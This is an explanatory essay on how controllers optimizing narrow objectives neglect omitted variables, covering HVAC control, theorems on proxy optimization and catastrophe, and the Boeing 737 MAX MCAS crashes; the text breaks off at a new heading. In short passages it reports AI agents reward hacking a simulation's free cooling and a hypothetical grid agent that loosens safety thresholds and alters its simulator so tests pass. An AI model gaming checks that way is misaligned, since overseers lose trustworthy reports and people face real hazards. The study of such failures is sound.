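# Why controllers with narrow objectives miss consequences that human operators would weigh

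## How a closed-loop controller works and what its objective contains

An automatic controller is a device or program that repeatedly measures a process, compares the measurement with a goal and acts to close the difference. Thermostats, cruise controls and aircraft autopilots are controllers, and a large factory may contain thousands of them. Each one has an objective, the formal quantity its designers built it to minimize or maximize, such as the gap between a room's temperature and the requested one, or the electricity a plant uses. The operator, who runs or supervises the same equipment and can override the controller, usually cares about that quantity too. But the operator also cares about things nobody wrote into the software, such as whether the air feels damp or whether one machine is wearing out faster than its neighbours. A controller can do well on its objective and badly on these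 other matters without malfunctioning.

### Once round the loop

The household thermostat is the usual first example of a closed-loop controller, and Pearson's textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* works through it with numbers. It is 50 °F outside and the thermostat is set to 55 °F. At 6 a.m. the schedule raises the setpoint, the target value the controller is meant to hold, to 65 °F. The thermostat's sensor measures a room temperature below 65 °F, so the furnace valve opens. Heat enters the house faster than it leaks out, and the room warms to slightly above 65 °F. The furnace then shuts off until the room cools to slightly below 65 °F, and the cycle repeats through the day. Room temperature is the controlled variable, and the furnace's heat is the manipulated variable, which the controller changes to hold room temperature steady. Engineers call this a closed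 loop because the measured result of each action feeds into the next.

Closed-loop control helps when something happens that the designer did not plan for. In the chapter's second example, a car with a throttle setting calculated in advance for 65 mph loses 5 mph on a hill with a 1% grade. A controller that keeps correcting the throttle from the speedometer loses only about 0.05 mph on the same hill, though it contains no information about hills. But because it relies on the speedometer, anything that does not change the speedometer reading has no effect on the throttle.

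The cooling plant of a large building has many closed-loop controllers. A chiller, which is a big refrigeration machine, cools water that pumps send round the building. The heat it removes goes into a second water loop, and an outdoor cooling tower releases that heat to the air. *Supervisory Control Strategies and Optimization*, a handbook chapter from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, follows a rise in load through such a plant. When a room warms, its controller opens a damper to let in more cold air. This lowers the pressure in the duct, so the fan's controller increases the airflow. More air now passes over the cooling coil and leaves it too warm, so the coil's controller opens a water valve. More water, or warmer water, returns to the chiller, whose controller raises its output to keep the outgoing water at its setpoint of, say, 7 °C. The chiller now puts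 more heat into the second loop, so the tower's controller speeds up the tower fans. If the load keeps rising, the running chillers can no longer hold their setpoint and another one starts.

Only the first of these controllers regulates room temperature. The others hold a duct pressure, an air temperature or a water temperature at a setpoint. Together, these setpoints keep people comfortable because engineers chose them to do so.

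### Three kinds of objective

Holding a setpoint is the oldest kind. Call the setpoint r, the measured value y and the error e = r − y. The simplest rule, proportional control, makes the action u proportional to the error:

u = k₁ × e

This rule has a built-in shortfall. If the error were zero the throttle would close, and a car with a closed throttle does not hold 65 mph. The loop therefore settles where the leftover error is just large enough to keep the throttle open, which in the cruise-control example is about 64.4 mph on a level road. A larger k₁ shrinks the leftover, up to a point. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, give a test process on which gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 50%, 33% and 17%, while a gain of 8 makes the loop unstable. The usual remedy is integral action, which adds up past errors:

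u = k₁ × e + k₂ × (the sum of all errors so far)

As long as any error remains, the sum keeps growing and the action grows with it, so the loop can only come to rest where the error is zero. This proof assumes only that the process does come to rest. The controller is called PID (proportional, integral, derivative), and its optional third term responds to how fast the error is changing. A 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper found that 97% used PID. Nobody writes out a cost function for such a loop, but it behaves as if its objective were to bring e to zero with as much u as that takes.

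Model predictive control does have an explicit cost function. The controller contains a mathematical model of the process, and at each step it uses the model to predict what various sequences of future inputs would do. It then picks the sequence with the lowest cost, typically

J = Σ q(ŷ − r)² + Σ s(Δu)²

where ŷ is the predicted value of the controlled variable, Δu is the change in the input from one step to the next, and the sums run over a fixed stretch of future time called the horizon. The search stays within limits on the inputs and outputs. The weights q and s come from an engineer, who decides with them how much tracking error is worth avoiding one abrupt move. A paper on damping oscillations in power grids, *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Damping IBR-Induced SSOs* (2026), has a third weight as well, on the size of the input itself. The controller applies only the first move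 of the winning sequence, then measures again and repeats the whole calculation.

The cost can also be in money. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, heated an occupied house in Indiana with a predictive controller that looked 24 hours ahead and minimized

0.80 × (highest hourly power, in kW) + Σ [0.15 × (electricity, in kWh) + w × |indoor − requested temperature|]

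The first two prices are in dollars, and w is a price on discomfort, in dollars per degree per hour. Every twelve hours the software chose the lowest w at which a standard comfort formula predicted that fewer than 10% of people would be dissatisfied, then multiplied it by 1.1 for the day or 0.2 for the night. The controller accounted for the people in the house only through w and the requested temperature.

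Reinforcement learning, the third kind, starts from a reward, and a program (the agent) learns from experience which actions bring more of it. The mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a rule for how the present state and action lead to the next state. "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough for this, with no need for earlier history. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the best policy is the one that maximizes the expected total

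r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, defined these terms for the chiller plants of two real buildings. The state was 50 readings, including temperatures, flow rates and which machines were on. The action was 12 settings, some of them setpoints and some on/off switches. The reward was minus the energy the plant used in each five-minute step. They set γ to 1 and added up energy over a fixed look-ahead, partly because facility managers find that easier to understand than discounting. They handled comfort through limits on the settings and readings, a technique called constrained optimization, rather than including it in the reward.

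### Layers

Real plants combine these methods in layers. In the standard arrangement, as Åström and Murray describe it, a higher-level controller sends setpoints to PID loops, which drive the valves and motors. ASHRAE calls the upper layer supervisory control. It runs more slowly by design, so that each loop can settle at one setpoint before receiving the next. The program that Luo and colleagues built worked at this upper level. The building's own control system checked each of the program's actions for safety and could change it before it reached the equipment.

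The upper layer can weigh effects that the loops below leave out. A chiller's own loop holds the water temperature and ignores what that temperature does to the pumps. Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026), in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, simulated this trade-off for an office building in Brisbane. Each extra kelvin of water temperature made the chiller about 3% more efficient, but warmer water must flow faster to provide the same cooling, and pump power rises with roughly the cube of the flow. Above about 8 °C the simulated pump was already at full speed, and the air fan had to make up the difference. The best setpoint therefore fell from about 7.75 °C to about 5.6 °C as the load rose. Two common rules that raise the setpoint used slightly more energy than a fixed 6.67 °C, but the differences were well under 1%, about the size of the modelling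 error, so the ranking of the rules means little. Still, a controller whose objective covered only the chiller would have raised the water temperature at high load, when lowering it reduced total energy use.

The operator supervises the controller, setting schedules and limits and stepping in when something looks wrong. *Chilled water plant optimization strategies can be deployed through traditional programmed sequence*, an article in the trade magazine Consulting-Specifying Engineer, recommends giving operators a screen that shows how the automatic setpoint changes work, so that they override fewer optimized sequences. From the control room, an override that corrects an omission can look much like one that discards a good setting.

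### Four ways a consequence goes missing

A controller takes account of a consequence only if its objective or limits include it, a sensor registers it, the model links it to the controller's actions, and it falls within the time the calculation covers. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

Chilled water cools the air and also condenses moisture out of it. An optimizer that minimizes chiller electricity and checks only the air temperature will favour warmer water, which will leave the rooms clammy. ASHRAE therefore sets an upper limit on the water temperature to preserve dehumidification, and a lower limit to keep the chiller's evaporator from freezing. Someone who knows about both risks has to add these limits, because the electricity figure reflects neither.

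The second gap is in measurement. When a single chiller runs, the water temperature at its outlet should match the temperature in the common pipe downstream. Luo and colleagues found that the two readings did not always match, because sensors drift over time, and that the readings jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. Integral action brings the reading to the setpoint even when the reading is wrong. If the sensor reads one degree high, the water ends up one degree too cold and the recorded error is zero. Luo and colleagues' agent learned to compensate for some miscalibration, which a plain PID loop cannot do. Sensor placement causes the same trouble in a house, where a thermostat near a lit fireplace can leave the study cold. People can also control the reading instead of the temperature it is meant to measure. Pearson passes on the story of a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory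 who was told to keep a reading below 300° and held the thermometer under the cold tap.

Sometimes a controller misses a consequence because the simulation it was trained on leaves it out. Zhao and colleagues trained their agents on simulated plants, and whenever a simulation contained a physically impossible source of cooling that used no energy, the agent quickly learned to exploit it. The resulting policy scored well in the simulation but would leave rooms hot in a real plant. The researchers exposed such errors by also reporting how much cooling each controller had failed to deliver and how warm the supply had become.

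The last gap is the time horizon. The plants in the study by Luo and colleagues had to balance the chillers' running time over several weeks, but the learned model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The team kept the order in which chillers switch on, which determines how evenly they run, out of the agent's control. They also used hand-written rules to set the number of running chillers, since no chiller was supposed to switch on and off more than once in two hours.

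Electricity bills raise the same difficulty. Many large customers pay a demand charge, a fee on their highest power draw of the month, but forecasts of weather and load are unreliable beyond a day. Engineers therefore use approximations. For ice storage, ASHRAE describes minimizing the peak on the first day of the billing period, then treating that peak as a ceiling until a later day exceeds it. Mulayim and colleagues scaled the monthly price down to a single day, which gives the 0.80 in their formula.

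Meeting all four conditions does not guarantee success. In one simulation by Zhao and colleagues, the agent ran a cold-water tank, and its cost included the demand charge. It cut the weekly bill by 7.8%, against 6.3% for the best hand-tuned rule, mainly by filling the tank at midday when power was cheap. But its peak draw was 275 kW, barely below the 279 kW of the plant with no tank, while the hand-tuned rule held the peak to 209 kW. A single hour of the week sets the charge, and in 100,000 training steps the agent did not learn to connect its earlier decisions with that hour.

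### Side effects and broken controllers

A side effect is a change a controller causes in the world that its objective does not specify. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2021), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, study the harmful ones and trace them to models and objectives that cover only some of the aspects of an environment that the machine's actions affect. One of their examples is a driverless car that drives fast through puddles and soaks pedestrians, which is optimal if the objective is to minimize travel time. Another is the driverless cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. Their objective, to avoid hitting obstacles, was sound, but the software lacked the knowledge that edging forward would scare the birds off, which its developers later added.

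Saisubramanian and colleagues exclude system failure from their definition. Zhao and colleagues encountered both system failure and the kind of problem the definition covers. A flaw in how their simulation passed on input changes left old values in place, so the chillers stayed off when they should have started. That was a malfunction, because the software departed from its specification. The agent that relied on impossible free cooling had no such defect, and it minimized the energy use of the simulated plant.

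A milder case, with real people, comes from the Indiana house where Mulayim and colleagues ran a reinforcement-learning controller for a month. The occupants reported discomfort three times. The first report came on the second day, when the controller had let the house get cold. The other two times, the setpoint and the indoor temperature were both 18 °C, which the occupants had requested for that time. Two complaints from one house are thin evidence about comfort, but they show how a controller can meet its target exactly while the occupants are cold. A drifting sensor is harder to classify, since the hardware has degraded and the software has not. The usual fault-finding checks a controller against its specification, so it can catch the stale values but not a concern that the specification leaves out.

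## What optimization does to variables the objective leaves out

An optimizer can change variables that its objective does not mention. The chiller optimizer that favours warmer water, for example, keeps raising the water temperature because each further degree serves its objective as the first did. It stops only when it can no longer keep the air at the right temperature or when it reaches a limit on the water temperature. By then the rooms may be much damper, although nothing in the software refers to humidity.

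In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that a system optimizing a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. He compared this to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and got exactly that. Russell made the remark in an Edge.org discussion of Jaron Lanier's essay *The Myth Of AI* (2014). He gave no proof and did not specify when the claim holds.

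### A budget that everything shares

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model in which optimization always drives the variables left out of the objective to their minimum values, provided the system settles into a steady state. The model describes the world by L numbers, s₁ to s_L, called attributes. Each attribute measures something a person cares about, and the person's overall value U(s) rises with every attribute. A second function, C(s), also rises with every attribute, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. This constraint works like a budget, of energy or money for instance, and raising any attribute uses up some of it. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

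The controller receives a proxy objective that increases with J of the L attributes, where J < L, and the rest are the omitted variables. It can change the state in any way the budget allows, and the only assumption about its behavior is that it eventually raises the proxy as high as possible. By Theorem 1, if the state settles at some point s*, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the state has settled at s*, where the proxy score is as high as possible, but some omitted attribute k is still above its floor. Because C rises with every attribute, lowering k by a small amount ε frees some of the budget, which the controller can use to raise an attribute j that the proxy includes by some small δ. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy score than s*, which contradicts the assumption that s* has the highest. So k must be at its floor.

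This argument does not use U, so the omitted attribute ends at its minimum whether people value it slightly or more than everything else combined.

### Nine units and three attributes

Suppose three attributes share 9 units of a resource, so s₁ + s₂ + s₃ ≤ 9, and none can fall below 0. The true value is √s₁ + √s₂ + √s₃, so the first unit of each attribute adds more value than the fifth. The proxy objective is √s₁ + √s₂, which leaves out s₃. The controlled system starts with one unit of each attribute.

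| State | Proxy objective | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1), the start | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| (4, 4, 1) | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| (4.5, 4.5, 0), the end | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| (3, 3, 3), the best split | 3.46 | 5.20 |

A controller that raises the proxy in small steps passes through the first three states in order. At the start, six of the nine units are idle. The proxy does not depend on s₃, so the controller leaves it unchanged and raises the other two attributes until the idle units run out at (4, 4, 1). Up to this point, true value has risen by exactly as much as the proxy. After that, the only remaining source of units is s₃. The controller moves all of its one unit to the other two attributes, which adds 0.24 to the proxy but subtracts 1 from the third term of the true value.

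Trading s₃ for s₁ or s₂ does more harm as the controller continues. At (s₁, s₂, s₃) = (4, 4, 1), a small increase in s₁ or s₂ adds value at a rate of 0.25 per unit, while a small decrease in s₃ loses value at 0.5 per unit, so the loss is already twice the gain. Trading away the last hundredth of a unit of s₃ adds about 0.002 to the proxy and loses 0.1 in value.

The proxy rises throughout, and true value ends at 4.24, above its starting value of 3. Watching only the proxy or comparing the plant before and after would therefore miss the fall in true value from 5. Detecting that fall requires measuring true value along the way, and designers often leave an attribute out because it is hard to measure. A short trial run is especially misleading because it is likely to end before the slack is used up. A cooling optimizer that starts in spring, with half the chillers idle, could look good for months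 before the first hot week, when more cooling in one place means less in another.

Theorem 1 determines the final state but not the path to it. A clumsier controller could cut s₃ from the first step, so there would be no good early phase to mislead anyone.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that ranks posts for users. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The proxy covers only the first two, which are easier to measure. True value is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The system starts from a chronological or random ranking, which scores well on diversity and well-being. As it optimizes the proxy, true value rises for a while, levels off and then drops below where it started. The same thing happens whichever two attributes the proxy covers.

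### How much there is to lose

In the nine-unit case the floor at 0 limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 concerns much lower floors. Its condition is that for every number u, the states that meet the budget and are worth at least u, ignoring the floors, form a compact set. Compact means closed and bounded, so a move far enough in any direction either breaks the budget or brings the value below u. If the condition holds, then for any proxy that leaves something out and any u, full optimization brings true value down to u or below once the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, this does not happen for some proxy and some path.

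Their proof of the main direction reuses the exchange from Theorem 1. Because the set of possible states worth at least u is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score. Lowering the omitted attribute slightly from that state frees resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, which gives a higher proxy score than any state worth u or more. A controller that maximizes the proxy must therefore end in a state worth less than u.

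Roughly speaking, diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the value it adds per unit of budget it uses. The set is compact if total value and total budget use are each sums over the attributes, each extra unit of an attribute always uses at least some fixed minimum of the budget, and every sensitivity shrinks towards zero as its attribute grows.

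*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives a two-variable example in which the result depends on the floor, or lower limit, of the omitted variable. True value is x + y, the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the controller maximizes a proxy, x alone. The best state has both variables at about 3.32, for a true value of 6.64. With a floor of 0 under y, the controller ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of 4.25. With a floor of −10, x rises by only another 0.07, and true value falls to about −5.7.

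Neth makes two objections to Theorem 2. First, it shows what would happen if floors were low, but they may not be. Second, its compactness condition excludes every value function that has a worst possible level, which is strange because a damp office is bad but not infinitely bad. The square-root example falls outside the theorem for a similar reason, and its proxy still failed.

He proposes two replacements. Under Minimal Balance, the best possible state has at least one omitted variable above its floor, so full optimization of the proxy must miss it. Under Actual Balance, some omitted variable is above its floor today, and any state with that variable at its floor would be worse than today, so full optimization must end worse than doing nothing. The nine-unit case satisfies Minimal Balance, but it does not satisfy Actual Balance if the plant starts at (1, 1, 1), because the controller's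 end state is worth 4.24 and the start only 3. An incomplete objective can do more harm when operators were already running the plant well. A plant that began at (2, 2, 2) would come out exactly even, and one already tuned to (3, 3, 3) would lose almost a full point.

A controller can cause a loss without causing a catastrophe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a scale for the difference. The upper end is the value people would get with no automated agent, and the lower end is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, which is typically far worse. A robot that knocks over a vase lands slightly below the upper end. Performance becomes catastrophic as it approaches the lower end, where the agent has undone most of what earlier human effort achieved. The definition alone makes no predictions, but it helps in interpreting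 theorems, many of which prove only that a controller falls short of the best possible performance.

### Objectives that mention everything

Putting every attribute into the objective can fail too, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In one of their settings, the controller's objective rises with every attribute that people care about and differs from people's own only in how it trades one attribute against another. The Pareto frontier is the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the possible states are bounded, such an objective can bring people down to a value of η or less exactly when some state on the frontier is worth η or less to them.

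In the nine-unit case, the frontier consists of all the ways to divide the full nine units, and the worst of them gives everything to one attribute, as in (9, 0, 0), which is worth 3. Maximizing s₁ + ½s₂ + ½s₃ produces that allocation. This objective includes all three attributes but does worse than the proxy that left one out, because it has no diminishing returns. Engineers often write objectives as linear weighted sums like this. In the heated house in Indiana, the fifth degree of discomfort added the same penalty as the first.

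Cross and colleagues also ask how much testing could help. Suppose a test passes any objective that agrees with people's values on all but a fraction β of the possible states. If people regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic objective can pass unless β is smaller than one divided by the number of states, which means requiring agreement on every state. In their example, a controller sets two switches for two trains at a railway junction. People rate the four settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a crash. An objective that matches the first three ratings but rates the crash 1 agrees with people on three of the four settings, and a controller that maximizes it causes the crash. With twenty switches there are more than a million settings, and a test on a random sample would almost certainly miss a single bad one.

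These results show that bad objectives exist, but not how often a real design process would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and call one of their constructions unnatural. A designer would be unlikely to accidentally write an objective that is right everywhere except at one crash. Wrong exchange rates between attributes are much more plausible, since nobody knows the right ones exactly.

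Another fault is to reward something that matters only because of what it leads to. Most setpoints in a cooling plant are like this. Duct pressure, for example, matters only because it helps keep rooms comfortable. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study the problem in a world with three states. The common state earns 0 per step, a stepping stone earns −1, and the goal earns a large reward M. From the stepping stone, an agent can stay or move to the goal, and the goal leads back to the common state. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability p, so a long wait follows every visit to the goal. The best policy is to keep trying to leave the common state and to move from the stepping stone straight to the goal.

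If M = 100 and p = 0.01, constant movement earns about 0.97 per step on average. Suppose the designer credits the stepping stone with +5, a twentieth of the final prize, because it leads there. Under this proxy, staying on the stepping stone forever earns 5 per step, while moving round the circuit earns about 1.03. The optimizer therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 at every step, the worst result this world allows. The theorem shows that the same thing happens when any fixed share of a state's long-run worth, however small, is mixed into its immediate reward, once M is large enough and p small enough.

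Designers add such credits deliberately to speed up learning, but the credits can also arise unintentionally when software learns its objective from human choices. A person who compares two moves will favour the more promising one, and a common learning method treats that preference as immediate reward. With unlimited comparisons of single steps, the learned reward provably equals the long-run value of each state plus a constant. In an earlier experiment, an agent trained on learned rewards for the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge climbed to the top rung of a ladder and stayed there without fetching the key.

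The theorem covers only the three-state world. The authors expect similar trouble wherever the states with high reward are hard to revisit and a promising but unpleasant state is easy to remain in. Room comfort does not fit this pattern, since a comfortable room can stay comfortable. A factory that makes its product in batches, with a long clean-up after each one, comes closer to it.

### How much a designer would have to specify

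The most alarming result concerns very capable agents. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment and picks whatever behaviour scores highest on a fixed proxy, where the proxy rates outcomes only. For comparison they take a robot that acts with no knowledge at all. It falls over and lies there, which is useless and fairly harmless. A highly skilled robot that pursues an arbitrary objective may do enormous damage, because it can actually rearrange things. They set a safety threshold V† between these two levels and ask how many bits of information about people's wishes the proxy must contain for the agent to stay above it. The answer is at least

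(1/a) × D(V†, v)

Here v is near zero and close to the value that skilled pursuit of an arbitrary objective produces. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. The term a is the largest chance, averaged over environments, that an agent can bring about any one chosen outcome. If most outcomes are unattainable, the designer has to describe a long list of roughly 1/a safe alternatives.

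The size of this requirement depends heavily on the inputs. With V† = 0.5, v = 0.01 and a equal to one in a billion, the formula gives about 2.3 billion bits, or 0.3 gigabytes, which is no obstacle. The paper calls the requirement prohibitive on the supposition that describing even one safe outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. The formula gives only a lower limit, so a small result doesn't guarantee safety.

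The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that one is bad reveals nothing about similar ones. This is plainly false for a plant, since anyone who knows that 35 °C is too hot for a server room knows that 36 °C is too. The paper extends the proof to groups of outcomes with the same value, and argues that groups might be no easier to reach than single outcomes. That may be true for an open-ended agent, but ordinary controllers in cooling plants keep every room between 20 and 24 °C every day. For that group of outcomes, a is near 1 and the bound almost vanishes.

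Their own example is a hypothetical agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its proxy is based on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds, which lowers the outage count, and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The omitted variable is the margin between normal operation and damage, which the agent reduces until a large blackout becomes likely. They worry that there are too many such tricks to list, although a designer could forbid this one once somebody thought of it.

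### When leaving a variable out does no harm

Optimization drives down an omitted variable only when doing so improves a measured one. The colour of the light in a lobby has no effect on chiller electricity, so a chiller optimizer will not ruin it. In other cases the tradeoff exists and is worth making. In Neth's example, x + y may not exceed 5, the true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. The controller drives x to its minimum, as a fully informed person would.

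Sometimes the measured and omitted variables improve together. In the Brisbane office building that Zhao and colleagues simulated, the water temperature setpoint that used the least energy fell as the load rose. At high load, a controller that minimized total energy should therefore dry the air better than one with a fixed setpoint in the middle of the range, even though its objective leaves out humidity. At low load, it would choose warmer water and dry the air less well than the fixed setpoint. An engineer who checked humidity only on hot days would conclude that the omission was harmless.

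The strength of the optimization also matters. The theorems concern objectives for which more is always better, whereas a PID loop has met its objective once its error is zero. It disturbs other variables only as much as it must to close the error, though that can sometimes be a great deal. An energy optimizer never reaches such a point, because a lower bill always scores higher.

Designers can deliberately weaken an optimizer. In their paper on consequentialist objectives, Marklund and colleagues study an agent that is penalized for straying from a harmless default policy. They prove that however little a proxy may reveal about people's wishes, some proxy within that limit, combined with some strength of optimization, lets the agent beat the default, as long as some of the equally promising defaults turn out better than others. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, guarantees that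 a right strength exists but gives no way to find it. In the nine-unit case, the right strength stops the optimizer at (4, 4, 1), and someone has to be watching s₃ to know that.

People can also change the objective as they go. At (4, 4, 1) the third attribute has become the most sensitive, so this is the time to add it to the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small improvements in the proxy increase true value if the proxy always includes the most sensitive attributes and the controller wastes nothing. The controller must also move slowly enough for people to react. A stronger version of this method pairs the most sensitive attribute with the least sensitive one, holds the others fixed, and converges on the best state. One such step from (4, 4, 1) gives (2.5, 4, 2.5), which raises true value from 5 to 5.16.

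Neth objects that this needs measurements of every attribute, and if people had those they would hardly need a proxy. He more modestly advises optimizing until things seem to be getting worse, then stopping to rethink. That requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse, which is roughly what an experienced operator has. It fails if the decline is too slow to notice or if nobody has the authority to switch the system off.

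A link to a measured variable can also protect an omitted one, but the link has to be physical. If a pump's bearings cannot overheat without raising a vibration reading that the controller keeps low, the bearings are safe from overheating. A correlation in past records offers much less protection, because the controller may find a way to change one variable without the other, as the worker did by holding a thermometer under the cold tap.

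### How well real plants fit

The shared budget is realistic, because chillers, pumps and fans draw on the same electricity and a plant at full load can supply only a limited amount of cooling. But for much of the year the budget isn't fully used, and nothing has to be sacrificed. The model treats the budget as fixed, so it can't represent an omitted variable that deteriorates only on the ten worst afternoons of the year.

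Engineers also tighten the limits on variables the objective omits. ASHRAE's cap on water temperature does this for humidity, and tightening the cap uses more electricity, at a rate a Lagrange multiplier would measure. Engineers can also prevent the controller from changing the variable at all. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the omitted attributes stay constant, and the proxy assigns the correct value to the others given those constants, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. Luo and colleagues did something similar by hand when they kept the chillers' switching order out of their agent's control. Both methods work for variables that somebody has thought of. Impact penalties, which lower a controller's score for changes relative to a baseline, are an attempt to protect variables nobody has thought of.

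Real controllers meet the assumption of complete optimization least often. In Zhao and colleagues' simulation with the cold-water tank, the agent failed to cut peak demand even though its objective included it. An optimizer that weak is unlikely to find every way to exploit the variables its objective omits. But this protection comes from poor performance, so it shrinks as the algorithm improves. The theorems also don't establish how fast a system approaches the end state, as Neth notes, so a plant might reach it in a week or run for years without getting near it.

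Finally, the models assume that the controller always has the correct value for the budget's limit and moves along that limit without crossing it. A real controller estimates the limit from sensors and a model of the plant, and the estimate can be wrong.

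## When the controller's model of the situation is wrong

In 1950 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned about literal-minded machines, which cannot tell whether their model of the situation is accurate. Such a machine takes the action that suits its model, and if the actual situation is different, that action may be useless or deadly. The theorems about omitted variables don't cover this danger, since a literal-minded controller can do harm even with a goal nobody would object to.

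Dekker and Woods (2024), in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, apply Wiener's warning to modern automation. They call automation wrong when its model does not match the world, and strong when its designers have given it the authority to act by itself, sometimes with more force than the person next to it has. They call it silent when people cannot easily see what it is doing or will do next. Such a system is often hard to redirect, so a person who spots the error may still fail to stop it. The thermostat near a lit fireplace has a wrong model of the house, but it is weak, and anyone sitting in the cold study can turn it up.

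A bad action can come from a false picture of the situation, from an objective that ranks the options badly, or from both. To separate them, imagine giving the controller the true picture while leaving its objective as it is. Suppose it assigns each possible situation x a probability b(x) and picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ b(x) × R(a, x)

where the sum runs over all the situations and R(a, x) is the score its objective gives to action a in situation x. A failure of perception lies in b, and a failure of the objective lies in R. If the controller would have acted well with the correct b, perception was at fault. Many controllers never compute such a sum and simply follow if-then rules, but the same question can be asked of them.

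### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to the 737 MAX so that it would handle like the model before it. MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. When this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. If a sensor showed a large angle while the flaps were up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It could push for ten seconds, stop for five, and repeat for as long as the reading stayed high.

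The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one. Even so, for each unit of control a pilot applied through the elevator (the hinged part of the tail that the control column moves), MCAS applied two in the opposite direction through the stabilizer. It also moved the stabilizer faster than the pilots' own electric switches did. Boeing did not mention MCAS by name in the manuals or the training.

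Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, reconstruct what the crew of Lion Air flight 610 could see and feel in Indonesia in October 2018. The left-hand sensor was giving a false reading. As the nose lifted on takeoff, the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, went off and kept going, while the first officer's did not activate. Seconds later, alerts showed that the left and right instruments were showing different altitudes and airspeeds. The captain called for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which the first officer had trouble finding.

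But the aircraft was climbing. When the first officer suggested raising the flaps, which would have been risky close to a stall, the captain agreed. Barshi and colleagues take this as a possible sign that he no longer thought a stall was near. Raising the flaps armed MCAS, and the nose began to drop. The captain had the flaps partly lowered again and trimmed the nose back up. If the flaps had stayed there, MCAS would have remained off and the crew could have landed. But someone raised them again, and the published cockpit transcript contains no discussion of it.

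From then on the captain undid each push with the thumb switch on his control column. He did this through 21 activations without telling the first officer, and then handed over the controls. The first officer trimmed too little, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

Pulling back on the column did not help either pilot. On a 737, pulling against a runaway stabilizer normally trips a switch under the cockpit floor that stops the trim motor. Boeing's design disabled that switch while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to add forward pressure while a pilot was pulling back. Pulling back would therefore stop the stabilizer if the autopilot was moving it but not if MCAS was, and the pilots had no way of knowing which system was moving it.

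The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed in March 2019, supposedly did know about MCAS. After the first crash, Boeing had recommended switching off the electric trim and turning the stabilizer by hand with a wheel in the cockpit. But by then the aircraft was flying too fast for the pilots to turn the wheel against the force of the air on the tail. The only other way to move the stabilizer was to switch the electric trim back on, which reactivated MCAS. The two crashes killed 346 people.

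MCAS would have done nothing if it had received the true angle of attack, so the failure began with a false sensor reading. How much damage that reading could do depended on the rule MCAS followed. The rule ignored the second sensor, and it ignored the fact that a pilot had just trimmed the other way for the twentieth time. Each of those corrections was evidence that the aircraft was not stalling, or at least that the pilot did not think it was. If the rule had treated the pilot's repeated opposition as a reason to stop, the same false reading might have done much less damage.

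It is less clear whether the pilots recognized the real situation. They had evidence that MCAS lacked, such as a stall warning on one side only and an aircraft that kept climbing, but nobody can tell from the recording what the captain understood. Barshi and colleagues suggest that he may not have been fully aware of the forward pressure on a column that was already shaking in his hands. They also stress that the confusion began before MCAS activated, because the 737's design leaves the crew to work out which side's instruments are right. Fear and noise make that harder. A person in the cockpit could have told that the aircraft was not stalling, but would have needed more than a glance to do so.

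### A robotaxi that pulled over

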